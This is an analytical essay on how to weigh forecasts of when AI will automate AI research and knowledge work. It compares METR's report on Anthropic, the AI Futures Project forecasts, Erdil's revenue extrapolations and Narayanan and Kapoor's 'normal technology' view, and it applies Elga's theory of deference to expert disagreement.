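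NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes new evidence on research taste from TasteVal, a P-Zero Research test that compares AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, and the measured ability has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Partly because of this test, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. But the test covers only how well an AI designs experiments and interprets the results, not how well it chooses problems, so someone who thinks choosing problems is the bottleneck has little reason to change their forecast.

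METR's report on Anthropic changed the project's forecast more than any other evidence. METR used an internal index that combines scores on many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable results. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the new pace at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

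METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but said this was very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. That figure is sensitive to both the pace and AI's share. If the pace is only 1.1 times the old one and AI's share is still 80%, the speed-up from AI is 8%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one but AI's share is 40%, the speed-up is about 1.4-fold.

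Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is also a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Research depends on computing power as well as people, so researchers who work 1.7 times as fast would normally speed up progress by less than that. METR's finding is therefore more dramatic if it is right, and sceptics have more reason to check it.

In November the project extrapolated from several starting points.

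| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported speed-up from AI | Mid-2028 |

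The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent, because most of the methods start from METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual or the measurements are wrong, several of the dates are unreliable.

The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance before this filtering, so the February date rests on a small and unusual set of runs. An observation this unlikely under the model may be a rare event, but the measurement or the model may also be wrong. Discarding the other runs means assuming that both are sound. Also requiring the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the date later again.

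The model's history is another reason for caution. The December 2025 version gave later dates in significant part because the project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that this speed-up was already large. If METR is right, the project had changed that part of its model in the wrong direction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and, to their credit, published the results, though they reached no strong conclusions. Forecasters whose dates have shifted by years in both directions within a year should expect to revise them again.

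METR's report is the clearest example of information the survey respondents lacked. AI Impacts' respondents answered almost two years before it came out, and the panel answered six months before. A respondent who has since read it can still cite OpenAI's data in defence of a later date. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own research a few days after METR's report and found only a small increase in the pace of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Many OpenAI employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so the company clearly found the help valuable, but its data don't show a runaway acceleration.

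### The year in the title and the forecasters' intervals

By the time the team published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because it was still their most likely year and changing it would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. They also meant the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than the team's average. Lifland helped write it despite his later median because he thought the story was plausible enough to be worth telling.

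When Kokotajlo later moved his dates back, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the change as an admission of failure and reported that a White House adviser was angry at having believed the scenario. Marcus has a point about communication, since people who put a year in a title should expect readers to remember it. But when the scenario was published, Kokotajlo already thought it more likely than not that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2027. Revising his median to a later date doesn't by itself show that the original forecast failed.

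Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 illustrates the difference between the most likely year and the median. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The probabilities by US presidential term are as follows:

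| Period | Kokotajlo's probability, early 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Current term, ending January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, ending January 2033 | 35% |
| Following term, ending January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The best-known forecaster of an early arrival for AI therefore gave it about a one in four chance of arriving more than a decade later. The intervals for superintelligence were even wider. In January 2026, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

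These tails are also long because the inputs to AI progress probably won't keep growing at today's rate. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it projects slower growth in computing power and the research workforce further into the future. If computing power doubles every year for four years and every three years after that, a milestone that needs four more doublings arrives in four years, but one that needs eight takes 16. In this example, a twofold error in the number of doublings needed becomes a fourfold error in the wait.

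Kokotajlo's forecast conflicts with the panel's, even allowing for a wide interval. He gave 76% by January 2037, while the panel's unconditional distribution puts the probability of its own version of AGI at about 20% by 2039. His odds are more than 3 to 1 in favour and the panel's are about 4 to 1 against, so his are more than 12 times higher. The milestones differ, but his, outperforming top experts, isn't obviously easier than the panel's, outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile.

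Kokotajlo would also still disagree with the surveyed experts if the current presidential term ended in January 2029 without the milestone. He gives only a 28% chance that it arrives by then, so its absence would not show that his forecast had failed. He gives another 48% to the years between then and January 2037. That is two thirds of the remaining 72%, so if nothing else changed, he would still give about a two in three chance of the milestone arriving before January 2037.

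The November update again shifts probability toward earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Even the lower end is above the 27% chance Kokotajlo gave a similar milestone by the end of 2028. The upper end still leaves a 35% chance that such an AI will come later.

### What laboratory staff can see

Insiders might justify earlier dates with evidence that other people don't have. AI companies use systems internally before they release them, and METR's report shows that this can matter. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks adding the unreleased models makes that reading untenable, and doing so raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times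 the historical rate.

Outsiders may see even less in future. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on circumstances. The most common reasons for secrecy were keeping an advantage over competitors and saving scarce computing power for the company's own research.

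In the interviews, researchers from the leading companies also took the prospect of explosive growth more seriously than academics did, although nearly everyone was willing to discuss it as a natural consequence of automating AI research. Inside information could explain this difference, but so could self-selection, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Money and loyalty could also make company researchers take the prospect more seriously. The interviews can't separate these explanations. The sample is also small and far from random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them found through personal networks and recommendations and seven through literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion".

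In a larger sample, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, company staff made forecasts much like those of the other experts in 2025. This gives less support to the idea of a divide between the two groups. If inside information made a large difference, it should have appeared in these forecasts, although few of the staff worked at the leading companies and the questions were not about explosive growth.

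Outsiders who get access provide a better test. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it went into Anthropic. The researchers changed their minds after seeing the data, which self-selection can't easily explain. However, they depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies and has since tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's staff also had inside information, and their report was much less dramatic.

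Outsiders should discount a finding they can't check, sometimes heavily. Hugo, an invented outsider, gives a superhuman AI researcher a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He thinks a finding like METR's would have a 40% chance of appearing if that AI were on its way and a 5% chance if it weren't. That 8-to-1 ratio would raise his estimate from 10% to 47%. But he can't inspect the redacted evidence, so he allows a 15% chance that some flaw would have produced the same finding either way. The two probabilities become 49% and 19%, the ratio drops to about 2.5 to 1, and his estimate rises only to 22%. A METR researcher who has seen the data and ruled out the flaw could reasonably believe 47% while Hugo reasonably believes 22%.

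Zvi objects that people should have updated earlier, since the companies had been saying for months that their internal progress was fast. But the companies benefit when people believe this. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the prospect of imminent AGI helps them raise money. This incentive is a reason to discount what company leaders say about their own products. It is a weaker reason to discount what Kokotajlo says, since he left OpenAI and now wants the companies to stop, though his reputation is also tied to early dates.

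### Closer study, and who does it

The other general reason to disagree with the panel is that the forecasters have studied the question for longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their scenario on trend extrapolations, wargames, feedback from experts, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes. The panel's members typically spent less than an hour on each survey. Most AI researchers work on a particular technical problem, and few have any reason to model how computing power, research labour and automation interact over a decade.

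This work makes explicit the assumptions that survey answers leave unstated, such as the speed-up in doubling times, so critics can challenge them one by one. It is less clear whether it leads to a more accurate date, because people who have studied the question closely still disagree. FutureSearch (2025) co-authored the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* and predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. More recently, Zvi accepted most of the case for faster progress but still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Close study may have given each of these forecasters good reasons to depart from a survey's median, but their disagreement means it doesn't clearly support any one date.

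People also choose what to study. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend years modelling its arrival, so specialists will tend to expect earlier dates than other people even if studying the question changes nobody's mind. A fair test would record people's dates before they begin studying the question and see which way they move. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's revisions are a partial substitute. The two have moved their dates both later and earlier, which suggests that they respond to evidence, but both started from early dates.

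The specialists also read, advise and socialise with one another. Mother Jones describes a small community in which METR's Ajeya Cotra and the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano are married; both issued urgent warnings after the report. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't make anyone wrong, and Cotra has called for far more and better evidence. But Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Christiano all raised the alarm within a few weeks, and a forecaster who treats them as four independent sources is largely counting one redacted report four times.

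## Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor: grounds for later dates than the short-timeline forecasters

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, is one of the best-known advocates of late arrival dates, yet he expects AI sooner than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less. The panel, whose definition of AGI also covers only non-physical work, puts the unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%.

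Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, expect a longer wait. In a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This timeline is far later than the date surveyed researchers give for HLMI, but compatible with the date those researchers give for full automation of labor.

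| Forecaster | Milestone | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | General AI, as Metaculus tests it | 2030 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |
| Panel's median expert, spring 2026 | AGI, unconditional | About 2057 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, November 2025 | AI at least matches people in nearly all jobs | After 2075 (implied) |
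| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Full automation of labor | 2098 |

Metaculus users give general AI a 75% chance by 2036, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour, while Erdil's 30% by 2035 is odds of 7 to 3 against. If we ignore the difference in milestones, a forecaster who starts from the Metaculus figure needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1 to reach Erdil's, and one who starts from Erdil's needs equally strong evidence to reach the Metaculus figure. Early and late dates both need evidence, though people outside the field often treat a late date as the cautious assumption, and Erdil complains that people inside it treat one to ten years as the default.

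Erdil's dates also depend on which event he is forecasting. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an account of a 2025 discussion, puts his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his date for remote work.

### Extrapolating revenue

Erdil objects to the usual argument that AI has come a long way in five years and has little further to go, because it extrapolates an unspecified trend. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would put AI's arrival a century or more away. He prefers to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry.

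He then estimates how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans in jobs that can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplies this by four for the world economy, adjusts for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, and gets roughly $20 trillion. At Nvidia's average growth rate, revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years, but growth this fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom. Erdil therefore favours a curve whose growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, which lengthens the estimate from eight years to decades.

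He writes that he would be surprised if AI revenue doubled every year for eight years. So far it has grown faster than that. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says OpenAI and Anthropic are on track for more than $200 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year. Those two companies and xAI together had about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If the projection is right, revenue will have doubled about five times in two years.

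Erdil's method gives very different dates from this new starting point, depending on the growth rate:

| Growth after the end of 2026 | Year revenue reaches $20 trillion |
| --- | --- |
| Recent pace (doubling every 4.8 months) | 2029 |
| Recent pace, slowing by 30% per doubling | 2036 |
| Doubling once a year | 2033 |
| Doubling once a year, slowing by 30% per doubling | About 2050 |

Erdil's own 30% slowdown now gives 2036 if it starts from the recent pace, so his 2025 claim that any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would put the date decades away no longer holds. However, this calculation replaces Nvidia's revenue with that of AI companies, which started from a much smaller base. The internet also went through ten doublings before it slowed, so AI's five fast doublings don't show that it will avoid a similar slowdown.

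The $20 trillion target assumes that customers pay AI about what they now pay people. If AI did the work for a tenth of the wages, the target would fall to $2 trillion, and even the slowing curve would reach that in early 2029. Erdil thinks such a discount is unlikely at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at tasks like online research, and he expects their advantage to keep shrinking as they take on work that human brains do well.

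### Chips, brains and faster research

Erdil argues that to automate all remote work, AI would initially need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people doing that work. His benchmark is the combined power of all human brains, about 10^25 operations a second. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, so the total would have to grow 2,500-fold to match that. He estimates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

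Wiblin reports that the world's supply of AI computing power triples every year. At that rate it would match all human brains in early 2032, but the cost makes this hard to believe. He puts investment at about $600 billion in 2026 and the long-run fall in computing prices at about 30% a year. On those figures, continuing to triple the supply every year would take about $25 trillion of investment in 2031 alone, nearly a quarter of today's world output. Anyone who accepts Erdil's benchmark therefore has good reason to expect a slowdown, though someone who thinks AI can do a job with far less computation than a brain has no reason to accept the benchmark.

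Another of Erdil's predictions has already fared badly. In 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip) or its equivalent. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise until AI had automated much of the economy. If revenue grows 31-fold in two years while computing power grows ninefold, revenue per chip more than triples. The true rise could be smaller, because this comparison sets three companies' revenue against the whole world's chips. But rental prices are separate evidence of a rise. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an H100 has gone up by half since December 2025, even though much better chips are now available.

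The other main dispute is whether AI can speed up its own development. Erdil thinks research needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, and that extra thinking can't replace either. He gives a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for several months without much growth in computing power. The 1.9-fold speed-up in METR's report on Anthropic is far below tenfold. But he also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, and METR's finding, if correct, contradicts that. OpenAI's report of only a small increase fits his view better.

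Erdil's date should therefore move earlier if revenue keeps doubling at least yearly, or if evidence confirms that research has sped up at more than one company. His date is also more than 18 months old. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts, including his, and finds that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Forecasters who discount the AI Impacts survey because of its age should discount Erdil's median too.

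### From benchmark tasks to whole jobs

The three authors agree that benchmark scores overstate how close AI is to doing whole jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes the same criticism of GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark built from realistic work tasks, and calls the approach "fundamentally flawed". *Lab vs. Life* gives much the same reason as Naam: easily scored tasks seldom resemble professional work.

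In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI on thousands of tasks from their jobs. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. Yet AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

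These two results could both be true if a project is a chain of tasks. If a project requires nine tasks in a row and AI completes each one 70% of the time, it finishes the project only 4% of the time. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% on such tasks by 2030, which would raise the success rate for the same project to between 32% and 76%. A large gap today between AI's success on tasks and on whole projects is weak evidence for a late date, because modest gains on each task could close much of it quickly.

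The chain assumes, however, that failures are random. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks models complete half the time on average, they always succeed at about a third, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. If most projects contain a step that AI never manages, being more reliable at the other steps won't help. A forecaster therefore needs to know why projects fail, as well as how often, to tell whether the failures are random or come from steps AI can't do.

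Software development shows the gap within a single occupation. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that people take responsibility for. It cites research on 100,000 developers in which coding agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

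If agents made coding eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% gain in releases would mean that coding was about 26% of the work. This is plausible, since earlier studies put the share between 9% and 61%. Even instant, flawless coding would then increase releases by only 36%, which supports the claim that further gains in coding won't replace engineers.

But this calculation assumes that AI can't speed up the other 74%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when AI can make one kind of decision, people move on to harder ones, and that companies will still want a person to be accountable. The first claim is a prediction about capability, and the TasteVal results on research taste already count somewhat against it. The second could hold even if AI made better decisions than any engineer.

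### Slow adoption and the date of HLMI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly make a claim about AI's effects on society. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they expect slow change even if capabilities advance rapidly, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

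In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early use by individuals, and the reorganisation of work around it. HLMI doesn't depend on adoption, so slow adoption is no reason to give it a late date. A forecaster could expect HLMI in 2032 and still expect most offices to employ people in 2050.

Kapoor and colleagues report that Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will require a feedback loop with the real world rather than come from scaling up models in a laboratory. That would limit the pace of progress. If they are right, slow adoption would delay capabilities too. The AI 2027 team instead expects progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, which needs far less contact with the rest of the economy.

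On an unchanged Census Bureau question, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. This looks like slow diffusion, especially beside the companies' revenue. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annualised 700% in the first half of 2026, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in six months. The number of firms using AI grew by only about a fifth over eight, so most of the extra revenue probably came from customers who were already using it and began to spend more. (Consumers and foreign customers also contribute, so this is only a rough comparison.)

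Heavier spending by existing customers suggests that AI has become more useful, which favours earlier dates, but most firms haven't adopted it, which favours later ones. Use can also be shallow. Narayanan's slides show that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

The labour market fits slow diffusion too. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, because economic growth is average and US unemployment is below 5%. New York asks companies that file mass-layoff notices whether AI was a cause, and they report in their essay on software engineers that only one company had said yes by late May. The filings covered about 25,000 workers, of whom AI affected 46. But companies that adopt AI mostly slow their hiring instead of firing people, and employment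 of software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

None of this does much to distinguish the two camps, because the joint statement says that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, and the AI 2027 team also expected gradual adoption up to that point. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar objection, that later effects need not be gradual even if early ones are.

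Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy such an AI by about 2035. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in improving itself, so METR's report should change their view a little. Higher benchmark scores shouldn't, because Narayanan and Kapoor already thought AI might reach top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.

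### Probabilities without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to numerical forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events (a reference class), as insurers do with car accidents; by calculating it from a tested theory, as physicists partly can with asteroid impacts; or by using her own judgement, which a good forecasting record may support. For human extinction caused by AI, they find no suitable past events and no theory, and they think a record of forecasting ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting one so different.

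Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at forecasts of extinction. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, because enough of those resolve to show who is good at making them. HLMI falls between the two, since it has no past cases or tested theory but does have many smaller milestones on the way. Their objection therefore applies to HLMI dates to the extent that skill at forecasting those milestones doesn't carry over to forecasting HLMI. The 2025 forecasting survey gives some reason to worry that it doesn't, since people with early dates scored about as well as people with late ones.

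One of their arguments doesn't carry over to arrival dates. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who never goes below 1%, even for much rarer events. Forecasts of HLMI mostly differ by more, such as 30% versus 75%, and a modest number of resolved questions can separate forecasters who disagree that much, although HLMI itself will arrive only once.

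Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses. The usual reply is that planners need some probability distribution anyway. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on retraining and save $5 billion if AI automates office work by 2041. The programme pays for itself if the probability of that is above 20%. Erdil's estimate is roughly 40%, and the panel's unconditional curve puts its own demanding version of the event at about 24%. Both are above 20%, so a minister could go ahead without deciding between them. If she refuses to use any probability and spends nothing, she is acting as if the probability were below 20%.

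Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks. This is sensible when nobody trusts the numbers, but someone still has to choose the range. They also believe that restricting AI would increase the danger, but a reader of their essay pointed out that deep uncertainty makes it hard to be confident of that too. Their prediction about jobs over the next 50 years has no better reference class than the dates they criticise.

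### What a bet reveals

Vasco Grilo, a writer on charitable giving, cited the late dates in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey and challenged people who expect much earlier dates to bet against him. He pays $10,000 at January 2025 prices if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolves by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person pays him the same amount in January 2029.

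At even stakes, only someone who gives superintelligence more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 should accept Grilo's bet. That excludes most people with early dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that an AI as good as top experts would arrive by that deadline. Superintelligence shouldn't arrive before that milestone, so he could consistently refuse the bet. Grilo suspected that people who turned him down don't really believe in short timelines, but he also offered to move the deadline for anyone with a later median.

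A believer may also doubt that she could use her winnings, because superintelligence could kill her, make money worthless or leave nobody to enforce the debt. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence would make her winnings useless, she needs to think it is at least 56% likely to arrive before the bet is worth taking. If she puts that chance at 50%, she needs 67%. Grilo, by contrast, collects in an ordinary world and pays in one where $10,000 may matter much less. His offer and someone else's refusal are therefore both weak evidence of how likely each of them thinks superintelligence is.

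Paying the believer first removes much of this problem. Suppose Grilo gives her $10,000 in January 2025, and she pays him back $20,000 four years later if superintelligence hasn't arrived. She can spend the money while it is still useful. If she could otherwise earn 5% a year on it, the deal is worth taking if she thinks the probability of superintelligence arriving within those four years is above 39%. Accepting would be good evidence that she expects an early date, though she might just need the cash, and Grilo would have to trust her to repay him.

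Deciding who won remains difficult. The Metaculus question measures the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence, so its resolution depends on the tests for weakly general AI, including the Atari game. If Metaculus can't tell when that milestone occurred, the question could resolve as ambiguous even though superintelligence exists, and nobody would pay.

Bets on nearer events are easier to settle, but they require the two sides to expect different things. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, according to Kapoor and colleagues. That November they all agreed that an AI able to do virtually everything top humans can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive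 before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the 2025 statement, the two camps now disagree about something they could settle within about a year.

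## How far to move towards the experts: partial deference in practice and in philosophy

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves a 25% chance that it will arrive later or not at all. He bases the early dates on his own reading of the evidence, mainly the growth in METR's time horizons. He keeps some probability on very late dates because he might be fundamentally wrong, and because some people he considers smart, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think such a long wait is possible.

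Alexander also defers about the middle of his distribution. He mostly follows the AI Futures Project, but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's because he tends to agree with Lifland's outlook when they talk, can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow research, and admits to "cowardly Outside View reasons". Taking the outside view means judging a claim by who believes it, or by how similar claims have turned out, rather than by the arguments for it. On adoption he listens to economists, who insist that new technology spreads slowly. He allows a median of ten years between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and actually doing half of them.

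Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, thinks expert disagreement should widen everyone's distribution. He argues that anyone who holds a narrow range of years while informed people differ this much is giving almost no chance to a peer being closer to the truth, although between equals that happens half the time. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that at least doubles the pace of science. His argument is a strong reason to avoid narrow forecasts, but it does little to determine the median. Two people could both accept it and keep medians of 2032 and 2050, as long as each gave real probability to the other's date.

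Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Ord, defers much less. He gives full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and doubts that deferring to other experts should make these estimates much later. He usually publishes numbers close to his independent estimate, to avoid chains of people deferring to one another. He says deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also increases the probability he gives to very early dates.

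Deferring to people on both sides of a forecaster's view can raise his probability of both early and late arrival. Suppose he puts the chance of AI arriving at 8% within one year and 50% within five. He gives 10% weight to a colleague who says 30% and 90%, and 10% to another who says 1% and 5%. His chance of arrival within one year rises to 9.5%, while his chance within five falls to 49.5%, so arrival after five years also becomes slightly more likely.

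### Treating a panel as an expert, a guru or a peer

None of the three uses a rule to decide how much to adjust. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which we can apply to an invented forecaster, Ines. She gives AGI, as defined for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 75% chance by 2039. The panel's median arrival year is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the panel gives it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

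Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with complete deference. He trusts his local weather forecaster's information and her judgement, so if she gives rain a 60% chance, he does too. He calls an adviser treated this way an expert. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he still trusts her judgement but knows something she doesn't, so he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. He calls an adviser treated in this second way a guru.

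If the panel were an expert in this sense, Ines would adopt its 20%. But its members answered before METR's November report on Anthropic, so it makes more sense to treat the panel as a guru. If she thinks the report would have raised the panel's figure to 30%, she should now defer to that number. To get it, she has to estimate how the panelists would react to the report, and they may react much less strongly than she did. If she substitutes her own reaction, she is no longer deferring to their judgement.

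Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He therefore spends most of the paper on partial deference, starting with advisers he calls peers. A peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be wrong if the two of you disagree.

Elga defends the equal weight view, which the philosopher David Christensen largely shares. It holds that when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are. In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after many disagreements you would be almost certain that you had the better record, and so that you were the better judge. Elga calls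 it absurd to reach that conclusion just by comparing your answers with your friend's.

Forecasters can easily make this mistake with questions that haven't resolved. If Ines disagrees with the panel on 20 separate questions and gives herself a 70% chance of being right on each, she will be about 95% sure that she is right on more than half of them. She may then cite the panel's poor judgement as a reason to ignore its AGI date, even though she hasn't seen any outcomes. Resolved forecasts, such as the panel's early miss on METR's time horizons, are different because someone other than Ines determined the result.

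Elga's rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than you. Before working through the disputed question, you estimate how likely you would be to be right if you disagreed, and you then stick to that estimate. If Ines considers the panel her peer, she ends up halfway between her 75% and its adjusted 30%, at about 53%, and her median moves from 2032 to about 2038. If she thinks the panel four times as likely to be right, she ends up at 39%, with a median in the 2040s. (Elga warns that his view does not generally amount to simple averaging, so these figures are only rough.)

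Ines can consider the circumstances of the disagreement when she rates the panel. Elga borrows an example from Christensen in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first friend can reasonably trust her own answer more, because people who get absurd answers have usually made a mistake. Ines can similarly discount a survey respondent who expects full automation in 100,000 years. But if the second friend finds $28 equally absurd, and neither has been right more often in past disputes of this kind, the first friend should again consider them equally likely to be right. Ines is probably in a similar position with some panelists, who find 2032 as absurd as she finds 2100.

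Ines can't decide whether the panel is her peer by saying its date is wrong, because the date is what they disagree about. She may have studied AI timelines for a year, while panelists spend under an hour on a survey. But the panel has 339 experts, and the median of many forecasts usually beats a typical individual. If she has no scored forecasts, she has no independent reason to rate herself above that median and some reason to rate herself below it. If she has repeatedly beaten the panel on resolved AI questions, she can reasonably claim to be its peer. She would need more than that to claim she is better at forecasting arrival dates, because people who expect early dates and people who expect late ones have so far differed little in their near-term scores.

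Elga does offer a way to avoid deferring. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer and need not give her view much weight.

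Ines could say the same about panelists who, in her opinion, misread benchmarks and underestimate how much AI will speed up AI research. But then Erdil could dismiss Ines just as easily, and everyone would defer mainly to people who already agreed with them. Elga accepts that people will defer most to the like-minded, but says the equal weight view still requires a substantial move when a disagreement is less deep. Disagreements about AI dates are mostly of this kind. In 2025 even the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor found no strong disagreement about the near future. The related questions also get answers every few months, so Ines can check who was right about them instead of assuming that she was.

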